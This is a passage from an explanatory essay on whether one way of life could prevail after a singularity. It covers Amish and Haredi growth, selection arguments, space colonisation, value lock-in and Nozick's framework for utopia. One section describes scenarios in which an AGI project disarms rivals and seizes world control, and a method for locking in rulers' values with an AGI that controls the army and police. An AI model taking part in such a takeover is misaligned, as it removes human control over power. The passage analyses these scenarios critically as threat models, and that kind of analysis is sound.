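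Whether children stay depends on what the outside world offers. Between 10% and 15% of young Amish now leave, compared with perhaps 18% to 24% in the past. One explanation is that those most tempted to leave have been doing so for generations, and the people who remain pass on their liking for the life. Another is that the outside world has become less attractive. It might become much more attractive after a singularity if it offered a guaranteed income and a few extra centuries of life, and Amish retention has not been tested against such an offer.

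Land is another limit. The Amish live only in the countryside, in households of about five people. A billion of them would form some 190 million households, and if each had a 50-acre farm, they would need more than twice the world's cropland. They could take up other trades, as most already have, but the Amish groups that farm least also have the smallest families and the most children who leave the Amish. Shetler and Anderson found that some households had more children if they lived near a church leader, though others did not, so scattering families in search of land could also lower the birth rate. Land would limit the Haredim less, because most of them like living in cities.

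Even a Haredi majority would not bring back pre-industrial life. The share of Haredi adults who use the internet has risen from 28% in 2008 to 69% now. They keep themselves separate through schooling, marriage and religious law. So of the two fastest-growing groups, the Haredim have more room to grow and also use more technology. The Amish would also have to change if they became a majority, because they could no longer rely on outsiders to make their steel and train their surgeons. Hanson thinks they would cope because the economy around them would be shrinking anyway, and suggests preparing simple, small-scale versions of our best inventions that they might agree to keep.

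In Overcoming Bias' *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson makes an exception for a future with human-level machines or an end to ageing. Most forecasts of the singularity include both. Machines could keep the economy growing however few people there were, so the fertile groups would not inherit a world in decline. They might still become a majority of humans if everyone else continued to have few children, but robots that cared for babies at night could change that. Hanson calls such robots a faint hope, but a superintelligence could build them easily.

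### Simple living amid plenty

Abundance would remove some of the most common reasons that simple living fails. The smallholders of the 1970s ran out of money, and a Californian commune in Bader and colleagues' sample broke up when its land was sold. A group with a secure income and its own land could continue even if it had a bad harvest every year.

Subsidies can help a community live apart, as they have in Israel. The number of Haredi men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, which Cahaner and Malach attribute mainly to more generous state support. Haredi men's move into paid work stopped at about the same time. Such support becomes more expensive for everyone else as the group's share of the population grows. If a country gives each member $10,000 a year, each person outside the group pays about $1,600 when the group is 14% of the population, and $10,000 when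 it is half. An automated economy could bear that cost far more easily than Israeli taxpayers can.

Money could also weaken such communities by making their members less dependent on one another. Amish neighbours rebuild a family's barn after a fire because otherwise the family would have no barn. If a machine could put one up overnight for nothing, the neighbours might still come, but the family would no longer need their help. The Amish saw this danger in Social Security, the American state pension. They objected that looking after the old was the church's duty, and in 1965 Congress exempted those who were self-employed.

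The example of Israel's Haredim suggests that people in a community can keep helping one another even when they depend on outside money. About 40% of Haredim volunteer, compared with 23% of other Israeli Jews, and they run a large network of interest-free loan funds. But a third of Haredi families live below the poverty line, so they still need one another. Nobody has seen whether these habits would survive if every family were rich.

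A simple life can still be meaningful when help is close by. The Amish have lived within reach of hospitals, cars and telephones for a century, and a larger share of their children stay in the community now than in the past. Someone who chooses to plough with horses still has to get the field ploughed. The danger of pre-industrial life would be missing, but few people who admire that life miss the danger. A group that wanted it back would have to refuse medical care as well as tractors, and parents would have to watch children die of illnesses that a nearby machine could cure in minutes.

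Very long lives would make the choice starker. An enclave that accepted treatment for ageing could keep its horses and lanterns for as long as it liked, and its population would grow even faster because old people would not die. An enclave that refused treatment might be asking each of its young people to give up 900 years of life.

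## Whether one way of life could hold everywhere

Villagers who give up tractors or refuse treatment for ageing choose only for themselves. Most forecasts of life after a singularity, however, are that society as a whole will stagnate, turn to religion or return to pre-industrial life. For that to happen, nearly everyone would have to make the same choice, and those who chose differently would have to remain few.

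### A minority that keeps growing

The main reason to doubt such forecasts is a selection argument:

1. Some people want growth and others don't.
2. Those who want it pass the wish on to their children, copies or successors.
3. They gain resources faster than everyone else.
4. Nobody stops them.
5. They therefore end up with most of the resources, however few they were at the start.

Robin Hanson's forecast that copied minds would multiply until they lived at subsistence has this form, and so does the argument that the Amish will outbreed everyone else.

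Suppose a group starts with 1% of the world's resources and increases them by 2% a year, while everyone else's stay constant. Its resources have to grow 99-fold to equal everyone else's combined, which takes ln 99/ln 1.02, or about 232 years. After another 232 years it holds 99% of the total. At 30% a year, a rate that appears in some forecasts of an automated economy, it catches up in under 18 years. The table shows results under other assumptions.

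| Change to the example | Growers overtake after | Share they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232 years | Nearly all |
| Everyone else grows by 1% a year | 466 years | Nearly all |
| 0.5% of the growers' wealth passes to the majority each year | About 340 years | About three-quarters |
| 1% of it passes to the majority each year | Never | Just under half |
| Unclaimed resources equal only half of what people already hold | Never | About a third |

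The third and fourth rows allow for values to drift. If growth is *g* and the growers lose a fraction *d* of their wealth each year to heirs who no longer care about growth, their long-run share is about 1 − *d*/*g*. If a quarter of each generation leaves and takes its wealth along, the growers lose roughly 1% a year, which is enough to keep them from ever becoming a majority.

The last row shows the effect of a limit. To overtake the others without taking anything from them, the growers must find nearly as many new resources as the whole world already has. This would be difficult on Earth but easy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

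The majority could also restrain the growers, for example by taxing them. At 2% growth a year, the majority would have plenty of time, because the growers would still hold less than a tenth of all resources after 120 years. At 30%, it would have about nine years. Competition between governments could defeat such a policy, as it has defeated some bans on technology. A majority that had lost interest in growth might also not care who was getting rich until it was too late to do much.

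One group could pull ahead even if everybody wanted growth equally. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that turn their output into more machine workers, so that a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Output might then follow a curve such as *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If two blocs that do not trade start with 51% and 49% of world output, the smaller bloc's output will have grown only about 25-fold when the larger bloc's reaches infinity under this formula. Real economies would hit physical limits first, but the gap could still become enormous.

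The strongest objection is that countries that fall behind can copy inventions instead of making them. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to stop this copying. People may also prefer not to form a bloc that leaves others behind if they foresee that some of its members could later be left behind too. If 51 people out of 100 did this to the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

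### Colonists selected for speed

Space would make minorities much harder to restrain. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, works out how our descendants might live in a million years at the edge of a wave of settlement spreading from Earth. Colonists send a "seed", perhaps as small as a grain of pollen, to another star, where it builds an economy and launches seeds of its own.

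The colonists who spread fastest reach unsettled stars first, and their descendants tend to inherit their habits. A group that moved 1% more slowly would be 1,000 light years behind by the time the leaders had travelled 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy. After many generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who spend almost nothing on luxuries. They also take great risks, since on average only one of the seeds that leave each star survives to settle another.

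A central government could prevent this race, but only if it acted early. While the economy near Earth was still growing quickly, the government could send better ships to overtake any rebels. Once that growth slowed, nobody could catch colonists who had left at close to the highest possible speed.

Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that the scenario's assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. The scenario assumes that conquering a settled star isn't worth the effort, so the first settlers can keep their star permanently. After the frontier moves on, life there depends on those who stayed behind. Selection hardly affects them, and they could use their star's energy to support monasteries if they liked. So even in this scenario, the hard life of the colonists prevails only at the frontier.

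Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, doubts that selection would determine even the frontier colonists' goals. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, he compares a civilisation that cares only about expansion with one that wants to fill the stars with happy people. The second can also expand as fast as it can, carrying its plans as data, which might slow its ships by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The gap could not grow large enough to matter, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

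In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted that this could work for colonists with "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that self-control is easier to program into a machine than to find in a human. Computers can also check copies of their instructions against one another, which makes drift far less likely than in living things. If Shulman is right, selection favours those willing to expand now, largely regardless of what they want in the end. A religious order, for example, could keep up with everyone else if it delayed building its cathedrals until no stars were left to claim.

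### One authority and lasting values

One outcome could become universal if a single authority prevented all the others. Bostrom calls this a "singleton", which *What is lock-in?* explains as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become one. The project's board would choose the AGI's goals. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate the economy, build a robot army and disarm its rivals before they caught up.

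Forethought admits this is speculative. It requires one place to progress rapidly while everyone else does nothing to stop it, but other governments could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chips. Control of space might also decide the matter. A Forethought podcast discussed whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space, given that SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

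A world authority would normally change its mind, lose a war or fall apart in the end. Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become so stable that they persist for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make this possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises the method:

1. The rulers write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
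2. They give this AGI control of the army and police, or build every military robot to obey the constitution.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. They reload an original copy from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

It is as if American judges could ask the framers of the US Constitution what they meant. Other technologies could help too. Rulers who did not age could stay in power, and they could design new people, or digital minds, who approved of them, so they would have little need for secret police.

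The arrangement would last only if the AGI had the intended goals, no outside power could defeat it, no discovery or natural disaster disrupted it, and the rulers never decided to end it. Even tiny yearly risks add up, so for an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of failure would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

Forethought suggests that rulers could secure permanent power in stages. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the government has only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Much therefore depends on whether rulers get better at staying in power faster than new dangers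 appear.

Hanson is sceptical that values could be locked in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that cities, nations and firms have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it needs constant repair as the world around it changes. He adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would probably face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument.

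Hanson's examples differ from this case because no city could restore its founders from a backup and consult them. Backups preserve the words and the machine that reads them, but they can't guarantee a sensible answer to a question the machine's makers never imagined. An AGI trained to protect "every citizen" would have to decide whether a million copies of one citizen were a million citizens. Having many backups would not help if they all gave the same bad answer.

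Lock-in could also preserve variety. Forethought points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets each one first could keep it indefinitely. Many groups with different ways of life might then each last for ever, with no authority above them.

### Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau

Bostrom doubts that technology will stop advancing permanently, whether or not people want it to. *The Future of Humanity* defines a "posthuman condition" as a change in human life at least as great as a life expectancy above 500 years or a population above a trillion. Bostrom considers three reasons technology could level off for good before that point.

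The first, that the laws of physics forbid a posthuman condition, looks false. The second, that it is too difficult to reach, would hold permanently only if every route, including biotechnology and AI, required a system too complex for anyone to build by trial and error. If people can manage each step, even a long series of steps only takes time. A permanent barrier to AI is especially hard to believe after what machines achieved in 2026.

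The remaining possibility is choice, which Bostrom thinks would have to meet four conditions. Enough people would have to turn against technology to stop its development. They would have to stop it everywhere, including in secret laboratories. The decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. And whatever made this possible must not itself bring about a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control probably would.

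A plateau also becomes less likely the longer the period considered. If society has a 1% chance of leaving it each century, the chance of still being there is 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.004% after 100,000. Bostrom thinks a cycle of collapse and recovery is even less likely to continue indefinitely, because a very stable government might at least maintain a plateau. Extinction and a posthuman civilisation both become more likely over time, because extinction is permanent and a posthuman civilisation might become steadily less likely to fall back.

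This calculation assumes that the chance of leaving the plateau does not shrink quickly. If it began at 1% and halved every century, people would have about a 98% chance of staying there for ever. The case against a plateau is therefore only as strong as the case against lock-in. Bostrom's fourth problem is meant to answer this objection, but it depends partly on what counts as a human condition. A hidden superintelligence that blocked new research and did nothing else could leave people living much as we do, and their condition might still qualify.

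The definition also limits which forecasts the argument applies to. The argument counts against a lasting return to pre-industrial life and against Vinge's golden age without superintelligence. But if medicine let people live for a thousand years and they then lost interest in progress, they would already be posthuman under this definition, so the argument doesn't make it unlikely that technology would level off at that point.

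### Many communities under one guard

Several of the predicted futures could exist side by side. In the benevolent-dictator scenario of *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark imagines a superintelligence that divides the Earth into sectors. One is for religious people, one is for those who want to grow their own food as in earlier times, and others are for research, art or pleasure. Everyone must obey a few universal rules, such as not harming others and not building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and people can move between sectors whenever they like.

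The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something similar without a dictator in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them, so the best arrangement is a framework in which they can found, join and leave communities as they choose. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that some of these communities could be highly illiberal. A minimal state's only roles would be to stop them from attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave. Nozick later wrote that what a society may force on people is an "ethics of respect", which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains as a set of negative rights, or rights not to be interfered with.

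The selection argument still applies to a mixture of this kind. If communities may buy land from one another, the fastest-growing one could eventually buy out the rest through voluntary sales. If they may not, somebody has to enforce the borders, and people who want unlimited growth cannot live as they please. The same problem affects voting. Forethought recommends fixed voting weights for the countries that run an AGI project, because otherwise a country could seize power by multiplying its population with artificial wombs or digital citizens. But if a country with 1% of the votes grew to have half of the people, each of them would have 1/99 of the voting power of someone elsewhere.

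The guard also has to be stronger than any community it protects others from. India guards the people of North Sentinel Island, who live by hunting and fishing and drive strangers away, by forbidding anyone to come within about nine kilometres of the island. The islanders keep their way of life because a state with a modern navy chooses to respect it, and they could do little if that policy changed. A superintelligent guard would have the same power over everyone. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is the same thing as a minimal state, and thinks this utopia is achievable only outside the state. But without any state, the islanders would have to defend themselves against outsiders.

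To leave a community, people need permission, knowledge of life elsewhere, something to live on, and a place that will accept them. The Hutterites, a Christian group who own their farms in common, give departing members no share of the property. Canada's Supreme Court upheld this in 1970, when men expelled from a Manitoba colony for joining another church asked for part of its assets. An automated economy could give people who leave something to live on by paying an income to each person instead of to the community. That income would not help people on North Sentinel Island, who may not know that they could leave, and telling them would break the ban on contact that protects them.

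Children cannot consent to the community where they grow up. Nozick rejected the idea that parents own their children but said parents have a "special responsibility" for them. Desyllas complains in *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* that Nozick does not explain where this duty comes from or whether anyone may enforce it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas partly dissented, arguing that the court should have asked what the children wanted.

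A guard could insist that every child learn about other ways of life and spend some time outside before choosing. This would make the right to leave more real, but it would also change the communities, some of which survive partly because their children know little about the alternatives. A strict sect might see the compulsory lessons as an attack.

The problem becomes much worse if parents can design their children's minds. Forethought expects that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and probably those of their children too. Even the Amish lose some of their young people, but a sect that gave its children an unshakeable love of its rules could keep all of them without confining them. The children would sincerely tell the guard that they wanted to stay.
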